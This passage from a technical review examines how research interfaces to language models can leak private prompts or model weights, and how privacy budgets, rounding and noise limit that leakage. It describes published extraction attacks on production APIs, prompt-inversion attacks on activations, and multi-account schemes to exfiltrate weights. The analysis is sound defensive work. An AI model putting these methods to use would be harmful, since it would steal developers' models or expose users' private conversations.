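*Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) describes Gaussian differential privacy, a more exact method for Gaussian noise that measures each answer's privacy loss by a single number, μ. For the Gaussian mechanism, μ is the query's sensitivity divided by the standard deviation of the noise (Δ/σ). Losses combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total loss from 100 equal answers is only ten times the loss from one. The choice of accounting method can matter more than the choice of noise. For 100 private means at ε = 0.5 each, basic composition gives a total ε of 50 and advanced composition about 59, while the Gaussian method gives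 about 4.6 at δ = 10⁻⁶. A host using a less exact method would therefore cut researchers off long before it needed to.

Even with exact accounting, the noise has to grow with the number of questions. If 100 means, each over 10,000 vectors, must together cause no more privacy loss than one, each needs ten times the noise. The length of the noise vector then rises from 0.21 to 2.1, the same as for a single mean over 1,000 vectors.

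### Filters, odometers and an empty budget

These totals assume that the host knows in advance the number of questions and the ε of each. But a team that sees a faint signal at layer 30 will want to use more of its privacy budget there, so its next question and the ε for that question both depend on earlier answers.

Rogers and colleagues introduced two tools for this case in *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016). A privacy filter stops answering before the next question would exceed a fixed limit. A privacy odometer has no limit and reports a running total of privacy loss that is valid whenever the researcher chooses to stop. Under basic composition, the filter simply keeps answering while the sums of the ε and δ values stay within their limits.

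*DDUO* (2021) explains that choosing the parameters along the way does not weaken the privacy bound under basic composition, but that the original filters and odometers for advanced composition had slightly worse constants than the standard theorem. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) then constructed filters that essentially match advanced composition. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) examines a more detailed accounting method, which tracks a whole curve of possible losses. It proves that an obvious filter for this method, which stops at a threshold, is invalid when researchers choose their questions adaptively. A host that adopts a sharper accounting method therefore also needs a filter proven valid for that method.

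When the budget runs out, the host has to refuse every further question about those records. Waiting doesn't restore the budget, because the answers already released remain just as informative. A second team can't replicate the first team's result with fresh noise, and a reviewer can't ask for another control. The limit restricts exploratory work more than confirmatory work, because a team that tests 60 layers to find one good one uses budget on all 60. New records come with a new budget, so a host with a steady supply of new conversations can keep answering questions, but this doesn't help a study of a fixed dataset.

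Teams can make a budget last longer by developing their analysis on an open-weight model and using the budget only for the final run. A host can also release one carefully chosen set of noisy statistics for everybody, since reusing them takes nothing more from the budget. The host should also tell researchers clearly when a limit has blocked an answer. In the web-advertising system discussed below, a blocked request returns an empty report that looks like an ordinary one, so a user can get biased totals without knowing it.

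### Why the guarantee does not cover the weights

Everything so far protects records, such as customers' prompts or training texts, and the weights are not among those records. When a program averages activations over a set of prompts, the prompts are the data and the weights are part of the program M, which the definition treats as fixed.

Differential privacy for the prompts can leave the model's weights unprotected. A program that ignores the prompts and prints the entire weights file satisfies it with ε = 0, because its output is the same for every set of prompts. In the evaluation-awareness study, the researcher wrote or chose the prompts, so noise calibrated to them would mainly protect text the researcher already has.

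A host could instead define two models as neighbours when they differ in a single weight, so that the guarantee hides any one weight. But a thief wants all the weights, and the guarantee weakens to kε for a group of k entries, as Bai, He and colleagues (2026) explain for tables of records in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*. At ε = 0.001 per weight, a thousand weights have a total ε of 1, and a trillion weights have a total of a billion, which gives no meaningful protection.

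At the other extreme, a host could treat any two models as neighbours. Answers would then have to look nearly the same whichever model was running, so researchers could learn almost nothing about the model they were studying. Bai and colleagues describe a similar problem in medical data, where one person's infection affects everybody else's records. Full protection would require answers to stay about the same even with every record removed, which would make them useless.

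Noise still limits what an answer reveals about the weights, but this limit is measured in bits and doesn't depend on ε. By Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, a vector of length at most 1 spread over 10,000 coordinates, with noise of 0.0021 per coordinate, can carry at most about 22,700 bits on average. Without noise, the same vector stored at 16 bits per number could carry 160,000 bits. With noise of 0.021, the limit falls to about 1,450 bits. A developer worried about theft can add the limit for each answer to its running count of outgoing data.

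A method can protect a model's training data without preventing the model from being copied. Zhu and colleagues trained image classifiers on private data, added noise to the classifiers' predicted labels, and used 210,000 of these private labels to train a new model that anybody could query without limit. The new model reached 91.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, while an attacker's chance of guessing whether a given image was in the original training data stayed below 50.49%. Their purpose was to publish a useful model safely. But a developer who fears copying would regard the new model as a successful copy, despite its nearly perfect privacy guarantee.

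### Substitutes that might cover a fixed secret

*Model Privacy* (2025) treats the model itself as the secret to protect. It measures a defence by how well an attacker can reconstruct the model after n queries, and weighs this against how much the defence degrades the answers for users. This is the right target for a developer, but the measure depends on how the attacker chooses queries and learns from the answers, so a defence that rates well against the listed attacks may do badly against another.

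*PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) treats the secret as a random draw from a known distribution. The guarantee is that no attacker who sees the output can reconstruct the secret, by a chosen standard of success, with more than a given probability. The host runs the program on many possible secrets, measures how much the output varies, and adds noise to match, so it doesn't need a worst-case proof. If the output hardly changes between possible secrets, very little noise is enough, even when the output has many coordinates.

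Zhu and colleagues point out that noise set separately for each answer fails against an attacker who uses one answer to choose the next question. In their method, the host tracks what a perfect attacker could have inferred so far and adjusts the noise accordingly, so the leakage adds up linearly. With a limit of 2⁻²⁰ per answer, in natural-log units of information, an attacker's chance of guessing membership is at most 50.07% after one answer and 56.89% after 10,000. After a million answers, the bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything. With a limit of 2⁻³², the bound is still only 51.08% after a million answers.

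For the weights of a large model, the distribution is hard to find. The host would need a set of alternative models and would have to run each query on all of them. Zhu and colleagues could do this because they trained 128 small classifiers, each on a random half of the data, but nobody will train a frontier model 128 times to set the noise for a research interface. Even if someone did, the secret would be which of the 128 models was in use, and the guarantee assumes an attacker who can already work out what all of them are. It does not address a rival who has none of the models and would benefit from obtaining any of them.

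Pufferfish privacy looks more promising at first, because the secrets it protects don't have to be records. The host lists pairs of statements that an attacker shouldn't be able to tell apart, such as "the model has 60 layers" and "the model has 61 layers", and the beliefs an attacker might start with. An answer may then change the attacker's odds between the statements in a pair by at most a factor of e^ε. Reporting probe scores at fixed relative depths fits this framework.

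Pufferfish guarantees don't necessarily add up, though. Bai and colleagues give an example with a database of random bits, say 1, 0, 1. Half the time, a program reports only whether each later bit matches the first. Here it would report "different, same", which fits both 101 and 010, so each bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The rest of the time, the program reports only whether the number of ones is odd or even, which also reveals nothing about any single bit. Each answer has zero leakage under Pufferfish, but the two together identify the whole database, and an attacker needs three runs on average to get both.

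Bai and colleagues then prove that Pufferfish programs whose losses add up in the ordinary way must satisfy inequalities much like those of differential privacy. If the guarantee also has to survive later processing, the inequalities are exactly of that type. This could work for the layer count, because a 61-layer model might give nearly the same distribution of answers as a 60-layer one. For the weights, it leads back to the earlier choice between protecting one weight at a time and hiding the model from the people studying it. The weights therefore have no close equivalent of ε, and their protection depends on counting bits and on how hard the known attacks are.

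### Whose budget to count

A limit on leakage means little until the host decides which answers count towards it. When parties collude, their privacy losses add up. *Cookie Monster* (2024) proves this for a web-advertising system that gives each advertiser a privacy budget. The total loss is the sum of the colluders' budgets, or in general twice that sum because of the public information they can combine. Colluding accounts can also reduce the noise in the host's answers. If 100 accounts ask for the same mean and the host draws fresh noise for each, averaging the replies cuts the noise by a factor of ten. The host can reuse the same noise for identical questions, but accounts can get around that by asking slightly different ones.

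In the earlier example, a compressed copy of a trillion weights takes 144 GB. If the limit is 1 GB per account, someone who controls 144 accounts across six institutions could steal the whole copy. Observers have found much larger networks of fake accounts on public AI services.

| Scope of the 1 GB limit | Most the party can collect | Whose work the party can block |
|---|---|---|
| Each account | 144 GB | Nobody's |
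| Each institution | 6 GB | Colleagues at the same six institutions |
| Each secret, over all users | 1 GB | Everybody's |

The limit per secret applies to all released answers combined, and even an attacker who controls every account sees only those answers. The limit therefore holds no matter who owns which accounts, or whether teams collude or only read each other's papers.

Several models can expose the same secret, so a separate budget for each model can allow too much leakage. If a developer updates a model slightly and gives the new version a fresh budget, researchers can use it to query nearly the same weights again. A customer's conversation likewise needs one budget across all the models that process it.

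Separate privacy budgets for each account can fail even when nobody colludes. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies the Attribution API, a draft web standard that lets advertisers measure which advertisements led to purchases. The API gives each advertiser a privacy budget on every user's device. The paper proves that one advertiser can learn more than its own budget allows if new data depend on results that others have received. The same could happen on a research host if one team's findings influence which conversations the host collects next.

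Tholoniat and colleagues also proved that adding a shared limit on top of individual budgets leaks information. Suppose many teams run a test that uses little privacy budget on the same records, and each asks a follow-up question that uses much more only if the result is high. The shared budget is then more likely to run out when the result is high, so a newcomer can learn something about the result from having a request refused. The excess leakage grows in proportion to the number of users. With an individual budget of ε = 1, the theorem applies when there are at least 18 other users. Tholoniat and colleagues conclude that individual budgets are useful for sharing out access, but only the overall budget provides a sound privacy guarantee.

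An overall budget is easy to exhaust, however. In an advertising system with default settings of ε = 1 for each advertiser and 8 for each device, eight fake advertisers can use up a device's whole budget. A rival could exhaust a research programme's budget in the same way without learning anything, and one honest team with a large project could also use it up.

A rate limit, which caps requests per hour or per day, doesn't cap how much information leaks, because requests differ so much in what they reveal. At 1,000 requests a day, a researcher who asks for probe accuracies receives about 10,000 bits a day. A researcher who asks each time for activations at all 60 layers for 200 prompts receives 240 GB a day, more than the compressed weights. Capping leakage per day is better, but an attacker with a daily allowance of 1 GB would still have 144 GB after 144 days. Rate limits slow an attacker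 and give people time to notice, whereas a leakage budget caps the total because it never refills.

Tholoniat and colleagues protect the overall budget with smaller quotas tied to real user actions, such as visiting a site, so that an attacker has to attract real people as well as register many domains. In simulations on advertising data, setting the quota for each site showing advertisements too tight blocked 16.2% of honest reports and raised the median error from 5.2% to 14.0%. A quota four times as large blocked fewer than 0.002% of reports, and the error returned to 5.2%. To set its own quotas this way, a research host would need records of what honest studies normally use. The host does have an advantage over the web, where anyone can register a domain, because it can check people and institutions before opening accounts.

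The simplest option is to divide the overall budget into fixed shares that add up to no more than the total. One team then can't use up another's share, and a refusal reveals nothing about what other teams found. A party with three fake accounts gets three shares, but the total budget stays the same. The drawbacks are that unused shares are wasted and each share is small. If a developer allows 10 GB to leave over the life of the model, about 7% of a compressed copy, and admits 50 teams, each gets 200 MB. That is enough for millions of probe scores but only 10,000 activation vectors, which is less than one copy of the activations from the 200-prompt study.

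## Experiments on returning fewer numbers at lower precision

The limits in the last two sections describe worst cases. Experiments measure how much an attacker gets in practice when a host returns fewer numbers or less exact ones. Most experiments cover the scores that commercial interfaces return alongside text, because anyone with an account can collect those, and very few cover activations or gradients.

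### Gradients and plain predictions

Milli and colleagues used image classifiers to test their theory about gradients. An attacker sent images to a classifier and trained a copy to match its answers. In one version of the experiment the classifier returned only predictions, and in the other it also returned the gradient for each image.

| Classifier under attack | Queries with gradients | Queries with predictions alone |
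|---|---|---|
| One-layer network, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1 | 784 |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 10 | 1,000 |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10,000 |

For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients cut the number of queries only about tenfold.

Part of this advantage comes from each gradient containing more numbers than a prediction. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so ten gradients contain at least 7,840 numbers. A thousand predictions contain about 10,000 numbers if each one includes a score for all ten digits. On CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 input values, the hundred gradients contained about three times as many numbers as the 10,000 predictions. Gradients therefore revealed much more per query, but not clearly more per number. A host that counts queries and ignores the size of the answers would badly underestimate how much gradient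 access reveals.

Milli and colleagues also tried SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many slightly altered copies of an image. It gave practically no protection, which makes sense because all the copies are close to the same input.

Attackers did worse without real images or knowledge of the model's architecture. An attacker sending random noise instead of real images to the MNIST convolutional network reached 84% accuracy after 10 gradients, but only 71% after 10,000 predictions. But gradients helped very little when the attacker tried to copy VGG11 with a ResNet-18, so keeping the architecture secret has some value. Later attacks on other kinds of explanation also needed fewer queries than attacks on predictions, according to the review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

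### What output scores revealed about production models

Until early 2024, some commercial interfaces returned log-probabilities for the few most likely next tokens and let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to a token's logit to make that token more or less likely. Two teams working at the same time found that customers could combine these features to learn facts about closed models. A model computes all its logits from one activation vector, so a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 produces logits that vary in only 4,096 independent ways. Someone who collects enough of these logits can work out the width.

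Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, attacked five OpenAI models with the company's permission. They found the widths of ada (1,024) for $1, babbage (2,048) for $2 and babbage-002 (1,536) for $2. Finding the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the team not to publish the gpt-3.5-turbo widths.

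The team also copied the final weight tables of ada and babbage, up to an unknown change of coordinates, for $4 and $12. They estimated that copying those of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do it. From the scores ada and babbage returned, they could tell which of two common normalisation methods the models used.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, studied gpt-3.5-turbo without such confirmation, for under $1,000. From nearly 6,000 outputs, they estimated a width of 4,600 to 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would push the estimate up. They then inferred about 7 billion active weights from other models of that width. The upper limit on the width was measured, but the 4,096 and 7 billion figures are educated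 guesses.

Neither team got beyond the final layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing that layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returns. Major providers have since removed or restricted logit bias, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026), and neither of the 2024 attacks works without it.

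It is less clear which providers still return scores. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) names OpenAI as the only major commercial provider that did, for a handful of models and through workarounds. But *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models return the top 20 scores. Policies may have changed between the two papers.

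### What each restriction costs

The ratios in this table come from measurements by Carlini and colleagues. Queries per logit is the number of requests an attacker needs to learn one token's score.

| Restriction | Effect on the attacker | Research use it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Return the top five scores instead of all | Up to about 2,000 times more queries to find a width of 2,048, but the bill is still only $2 | Cheap access to the full distribution over next tokens |
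| Return one score and allow only a small fixed bias | 4 times more queries per logit than with five scores, and about 6 bits of precision instead of 23 | Comparing several candidate tokens in one request; strong control over wording |
| Return no scores but keep logit bias | About 15 times more queries per logit than with five scores | Direct measures of the model's confidence; checks on which model produced an output |
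| Remove logit bias | Stops both 2024 attacks | Constrained text generation; imitating fine-tuning by shifting scores |
| Store the weights at 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 | No meaningful change | Very little, since quality barely changes |

Returning no scores looked like a stronger defense at first. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that it would raise the price of the outputs they needed from about $500 to about $16,000, a factor of 32, if the attacker used a search method published in 2023. Carlini and colleagues found a better method that reduced the factor to 15. They calculated that if logits were spread evenly over a fixed range, any attack without scores would need at least about 3 queries per logit at the precision they reached, compared with the 3.7 they used, so the factor couldn't fall much further. But they consider that assumption unrealistic.

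The extra cost may also fall only on the first attacker. Finlayson and colleagues point out that once somebody has collected enough full outputs from a model, later attackers can reconstruct a new output from about 800 queries instead of 20,000. The first attacker can publish the collection, and a limit on each account does not prevent others from using it.

Some milder restrictions allow more research. A host can let researchers use scores and logit bias only in separate requests. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this makes the attack about ten times as expensive. A host can also replace logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which blocks the attack but still supports some uses of constrained generation.

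Removing scores altogether also limits outside scrutiny. Finlayson and colleagues showed that full outputs can identify which model produced them, and can reveal whether a provider has silently retrained a model or only changed its hidden prompt. They concluded that the benefits of this openness outweigh the harm to developers. That is reasonable for interfaces that expose a model's width, which is of limited use to a thief, but their argument doesn't cover interfaces that reveal more.

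### Rounding and query limits

Carlini and colleagues tested lower precision by storing the weights of Llama-7B, an open model, at 8 and 4 bits. The attack recovered the same width in the same number of queries. Precision had a small effect on the result for GPT-2 Small, where the attack recovered a width of 757 instead of 768 because some of that model's dimensions vary so little that ordinary low-precision arithmetic hides them.

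These tests reduced the precision of the model's own arithmetic. Neither 2024 team tested rounding the scores just before returning them. Modest rounding would probably not hide the model's width, because 100,000 scores that depend on 4,096 values give an attacker about 24 scores for each unknown, and the rounding errors partly average out.

Rounding can even create a leak. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) describes an interface that returns only the chosen token and accepts a logit bias. In principle, an attacker can learn only the differences between logits, not an amount added equally to all of them. But computers store large numbers more coarsely than small ones, so rounding after the bias is added also reveals the common amount. The experiment recovered a small model's full output table of 512 × 64 weights, up to a change of coordinates. The proposed fix is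 to subtract the largest logit before adding the bias, which keeps the control users want.

The babbage attack used as many as 4 million queries, so at a limit of 1,000 queries a day it could take one account up to 11 years. If the interface returned all logits, slightly more than 2,048 queries would be enough, which would take about two days. An honest researcher could easily run a probing study with 200 prompts under the same limit. But a team that needs 500 million activation vectors for a sparse dictionary would wait 500 days, even if every query returned activations for 1,000 tokens.

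Carlini and colleagues considered a narrower limit on the number of biased queries for each prompt. The host would have to set this limit independently of the model's width, or the limit would reveal the width. To stop attackers from evading the limit with multiple accounts, the host would also have to pool records of all users' queries, which creates a privacy risk.

### What still leaks from narrower interfaces

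Attackers have found other sources of information since providers restricted logit bias. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* presents a method that estimates a model's width, depth and number of weights without logit bias. Some attacks don't need scores at all. *From Models to Services* (2026), an overview of attacks on hosted models, describes LLMmap, a tool that distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy after 8 exchanges of text.

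An interface can also return the order of the tokens without their scores. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) shows that this order is a signature that identifies a model and changes with any change to the weights. A host that wants to let auditors check which model it is running might therefore return only rankings. Recovering the shape of the output layer more exactly is much harder. The best known method needs a number of queries that grows with the cube of the width, or on the order of 70 billion for a width of 4,096.

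Returning only a few numbers per output token can also reveal a good deal about private inputs. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) tested how well an attacker could recover a model's exact input from its output. The attack worked almost as well with 0.2% of the logits as with all of them. With only the top entry for each output token, it recovered 1.6% of inputs after one token and 69% after 100, so longer outputs made up for having fewer numbers per token. The experiments used open models loaded locally, and an attacker without the weights would have a harder time.

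*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an attack for recovering hidden prompts through closed interfaces. The attack needs log-probabilities for a fixed set of tokens, equal in number to the model's hidden dimension. Customers could still work these out through OpenAI's interface, using roughly one extra query for each extra bit of precision.

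### The nearest test on activations

Fedzechkina and colleagues at Apple compared activations with narrower outputs. They gave images to three open models that accept them and asked for a one-word answer on whether a certain object was present. They then trained probes to predict facts about the image that the question had not mentioned. In one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, less of this information leaked as the output narrowed. A probe that learned nothing would detect a person 50% of the time and be off by 2.00 when counting the other objects.

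| What the probe sees | Detects a person in a photograph | Average error in counting other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the best layer | 94% | 0.60 |
| Two numbers per layer, computed from activations | 90% | 0.94 |
| The largest logits, two for every layer in the model | 73% | 1.27 |
| The top 20 logits | 58% | 1.55 |
| The logits for "yes" and "no" only | 50% | 1.78 |

The experiment in the second row is the closest to a test of restricted internal access. It replaced each layer's entire activation vector with two numbers that estimate how strongly the layer favours "yes" and "no". These numbers still kept nearly all the information about whether a person was in the picture. The same number of final logits revealed less about such background details, but about as much about the object in the question.

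Returning only the top 20 logits reduced the leak considerably but didn't stop it. Probes did better than chance after training on as few as 100 queries, and the gains levelled off at around 5,000. A limit of 1,000 queries a day would therefore delay this attack by less than a week. The experiment returned numbers for each image separately, so it didn't test what an average over many images would reveal. It measured leaks about inputs, not whether weights could be recovered.

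### How far the results apply to internal access

The evidence on the model's width carries over easily. Carlini and colleagues' method worked on commercial models and on open models of up to 65 billion weights, and researchers with internal access don't need it, since the length of any activation vector is the width. Restrictions on logits also protect much less when the same researcher can read the last layer's activations, because the linear calculation then gives the final layer exactly.

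Deeper layers are a different matter. Carlini and colleagues list five reasons why attacks that rebuild whole small networks fail on production language models:

- The models take whole tokens as input, so an attacker can't make tiny changes to it.
- They use different activation functions from the small networks.
- They contain parts such as attention that the attacks can't handle.
- They are vastly larger.
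- Their interfaces return numbers of limited precision.

Internal access weakens the first and last of these obstacles but leaves the other three in place. A researcher allowed to edit activations can make tiny changes, and an interface may return activations at full precision. Rounding activations would restore some of the lost protection, but no one seems to have published a measurement of how much it would slow an attack on a large language model's weights.

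The evidence on gradients is just as limited. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) treats gradient-based extraction as a separate class of attack, but Milli and colleagues' experiments used small image classifiers. The advantage of gradients fell from several hundredfold to tenfold as the networks grew. It might fall further for a model with a trillion weights, but three or four sizes of image classifier are too few to extrapolate that far.

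## Experiments on adding noise to activations and gradients

A host can add random noise of any size, whereas rounding changes a number by at most half a rounding step. Most experiments with noisy activations come from split inference, in which a user's device runs the first layers of a language model and a server runs the rest. The server sees the activations, and the user wants to keep it from recovering the prompt, much as a research host might want to keep a researcher from recovering customers' conversations. The experiments therefore measure whether an attacker can recover the input text, not how much noise would slow an attack on the weights.

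### Where the host can add noise

| Placement | What it protects | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings, before the first layer | The text of each prompt, in everything the model computes afterwards | The researcher observes a model working from damaged input |
| Each exported activation or gradient | The text behind that one vector | Each vector needs enough noise on its own |
| Each training example's gradient, during training | Whether an example was in the training set | Prompts that the finished model processes later get no protection |
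| The final statistic, such as a mean or a probe score | Any single record behind the statistic | The researcher never sees individual activations |

Differential privacy requires far more noise for a single vector than for a summary. In the earlier private-mean example, a mean over 10,000 vectors needed noise with a length of 0.21. At the same ε and δ, exporting one such vector requires noise with a length of about 2,100. Experimenters therefore use much larger values of ε, or add noise with no formal guarantee and test whether known attacks still work. Such tests can't rule out better attacks.

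Noise can also be added during the model's computation. *SpliTEE* (2026) describes an enclave that adds noise before it sends work to a faster but untrusted graphics processor. Removing the noise from the result leaves small arithmetic errors, which build up and can make the model's replies less accurate. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) tested defenses against attackers who reconstruct a prompt from the reply, and found that adding noise to a model's first layer worked better than making replies more varied.

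### How much text clean activations reveal

Different prompts almost always produce different activations, so in principle the activations identify the prompt exactly. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves this and gives an algorithm that an attacker with the weights can use to recover the prompt. The algorithm provably still works if noise moves an activation vector by less than half its distance from the nearest wrong candidate.

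An outside researcher studying a closed model doesn't have its weights, but can submit texts and see the activations they produce. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) studied attackers with this kind of access, such as a dishonest safety auditor. A separate model was trained to translate activations from the middle layer of Llama-3 models back into text. For prompts of roughly 1,000 tokens, the reconstruction scored 81.6 out of 100 for token overlap with the original. The translating model must be trained on text similar to the prompts it reconstructs. After training on general instructions, it did well on descriptions of mental health problems but produced nothing meaningful from coding prompts. An attacker with the weights needs no such training, and scored 86.88 on a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens.

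Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) concluded in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* that even the last-layer activations of GPT-2, a small older model, are as sensitive as the original text.

### What it takes to stop recovery

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) describes a proposal to add a little noise to embeddings, the vectors that search systems use to compare texts. The noise was supposed to prevent recovery of the original text while barely harming search. Experiments on activations inside language models have been less encouraging.

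In *DP-Forward*, Du, Yue and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on BERT, a language model with about 110 million weights. They scaled the activations at one layer to a fixed length, added Gaussian noise, and passed the result to the remaining layers. They also fine-tuned the model under the same noise so that it could adapt.

Noise reduced accuracy less in deeper layers. At a stated ε of about 8, the model's accuracy at judging whether a film review was positive was 63% with noise on the input embeddings, 81% with noise after the first layer, and 91% with noise at the output, against 92% without noise. But Du and colleagues ran their word-recovery attacks only on the input embeddings, so they did not test whether noise at the output layer, where accuracy stayed high, prevents word recovery.

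The ε of 8 also assumes that somebody shuffles each user's record among many others. If a researcher sees individual activations, only the weaker, unshuffled guarantee applies. Under that guarantee, accuracy at the output layer was 60% at ε = 1, 77% at ε = 4 and 92% at ε = 16. An ε of 16 allows an attacker to be almost certain whether a record is present.

Du and colleagues ran a different attack at the output layer, training a small classifier to predict a film's genre from the activations. It was right 69% of the time without noise. With noise, it answered "action" almost every time and was right 28% of the time. The classifier is effectively a probe, so a researcher trying to study genre would have failed just as the attacker did. Sentiment probably remained readable because the team had fine-tuned the model to keep it readable through the noise. Outside researchers study finished models,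 which don't get that extra training. When Du and colleagues added the noise to a model that had not trained with it, sentiment accuracy fell by about ten points, to 78%.

| Model and placement | Noise | Text recovered | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, input embeddings (Du and colleagues) | ε ≈ 8 after shuffling | 12–25% of tokens, down from 100% | 50–66% accuracy on three tasks, down from 84–92% |
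| Llama-3-8B, input embeddings (Dong and colleagues) | σ = 0.01 | Almost as much as without noise | Below 40% on the MMLU knowledge exam |
| Llama-3-8B, input embeddings (Dong and colleagues) | σ = 0.05 | Attack fails | About 25% on MMLU, the score for guessing |
| Llama-3-8B, middle layer (Dong and colleagues) | ε = 5,000 | As much as without noise | Mild loss on MMLU |

The values of σ are not comparable between studies, because models differ in the size of their activations, but the pattern is similar. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) recovered 87.66% of prompt tokens at σ = 0.1. More noise lowered recovery slightly and badly damaged the model's output. Rounding activations to 8 bits barely reduced recovery, and rounding to 4 bits reduced it sharply but also ruined the output. By contrast, the version of Dong and colleagues' attack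 that uses the weights recovered nothing meaningful at even the mildest differential privacy setting they tried.

In the single-author preprint *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) searched more systematically for a compromise, testing 1,536 settings of Gaussian noise across 32 layers of five open models. A setting counted as a compromise if the model chose the same next token as it did without noise at least half the time, and an attacker picked the right prompt from a bank of about 50,000 candidates at most half the time. No setting met both conditions, even after Bell lowered the first threshold to 20%. The attacker's task was easier than reconstructing an unknown text, since the right answer was on the list, but an attacker might realistically want to check whether a known text passed through a system.

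Bell also showed that a defence can look effective when tested only against an attacker who doesn't know how it works. On Mistral-7B, Bell concentrated noise in directions where prompts differ a lot but the model's predictions change little. This cut an attacker's success to 7%, compared with 93–95% for other kinds of noise that did the same damage to the predictions. An attacker who knew the shape of the noise and gave those directions less weight succeeded every time.

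In another of Bell's tests, an attacker tried to reconstruct 32-token prompts from GPT-2 Small's middle layer, using one activation vector per token. Without noise, the attacker recovered 94% of the prompts exactly. With equal noise in every direction (σ = 5), the attacker still recovered 22.6% of prompts exactly and 95% of individual tokens. Noise shaped to each coordinate's effect on predictions reduced exact recovery to zero, but like every other protective setting, it left the model rarely choosing its original next token. An attacker who saw only the last token's vector, without noise, recovered 7.8% of tokens and no complete prompt. A host that exports one vector per prompt therefore reveals much less to this kind of attack.

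Newer defences use more carefully designed noise. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) found random noise largely ineffective, and got a better trade-off from noise tuned to maximise the attacker's errors. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) passes activations through a small trained bottleneck and reports up to 35% less attack success than existing defences. *Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference* (2026) replaces Gaussian noise with random rounding and gets better text at the same level of attack success. Bell's result on Mistral is a reason to wait for tests against attackers who adapt before relying on these defences. Bell also reached a workable compromise by training a new type of model from scratch, but that model predicted text considerably worse than an ordinary one, and the method cannot protect a model that already exists.

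*Split-and-Denoise* (2023) adds noise on the user's device, then reduces its effect on the server's output there. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes SAP, which adds less noise to the tokens that matter most for the task. Denoising suits split inference because the user who receives the clean result already owns the prompt. It doesn't suit research access, where the noise is meant to limit what the recipient can learn.

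In split inference, the server has to continue from noisy activations, so the noise degrades the reply. Research access avoids this problem because the host can run the model without noise and add noise only to the copy of the activations it exports. The losses on MMLU are therefore an imperfect guide to what a researcher would lose, which is the information that the noise hides in the exported copy. Among these experiments, the genre test comes closest to measuring that loss.

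### Gradients and explanations

The standard way to add noise to gradients is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which limits the length of each training example's gradient and adds noise to the sum. Du and colleagues tested it at ε ≈ 8. Attackers who guessed whether a review had been in the training set were right 58% of the time, compared with about 65% against the ordinary model. Sentiment accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. The word-recovery attacks on later prompts still succeeded almost every time. DP-SGD would suit a host that fine-tunes a model on private conversations and then lets researchers query the result.

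Researchers more often want the gradient of an output with respect to an input or an activation, for example to explain which words drove a decision. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (Patel, Shokri and Zick, 2020) studies the privacy of such results. The amount of noise an explanation needs depends on how many records go into it. If the host fits one simple scoring rule to the model's answers on thousands of private texts, each text has little influence, and modest noise can hide it. A gradient at one private prompt depends entirely on that prompt, so it needs as much noise as a single activation vector.

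Noise also protects the model poorly when gradients repeat the same information, as those of a linear probe do. If the host adds noise ten times as large as a typical probe weight, a researcher can reduce it to a tenth of a typical weight by averaging the gradients from 10,000 different prompts. In a deep network the gradient changes from prompt to prompt, so averaging is less direct, but the experiments above don't show how much protection that adds.

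### How noise averages away

If a host adds fresh noise of size σ to each answer, averaging k answers to the same question reduces the noise to σ/√k. Honest researchers and attackers can both do this to get a precise number, so fresh noise mainly raises the number of queries they need.

*Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) measured how closely an attacker could estimate a private number in an AI agent's prompts by combining several noisy versions of it. The estimate was off by 12.3% after 4 queries, 8.6% after 8 and 5.9% after 16, roughly as the formula predicts. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) tested averaging on logits and found that independent noise began to fail at about 40 repeats. The arithmetic is the same for activations, but neither experiment used activations.

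To stop users from averaging out the noise over repeated queries, the host usually computes it from the prompt and a secret key, so the same prompt always returns the same noisy vector. The watermarking paper's own defences work this way. However, a second team that reruns a job gets the same error as the first and may mistake the agreement for a replication.

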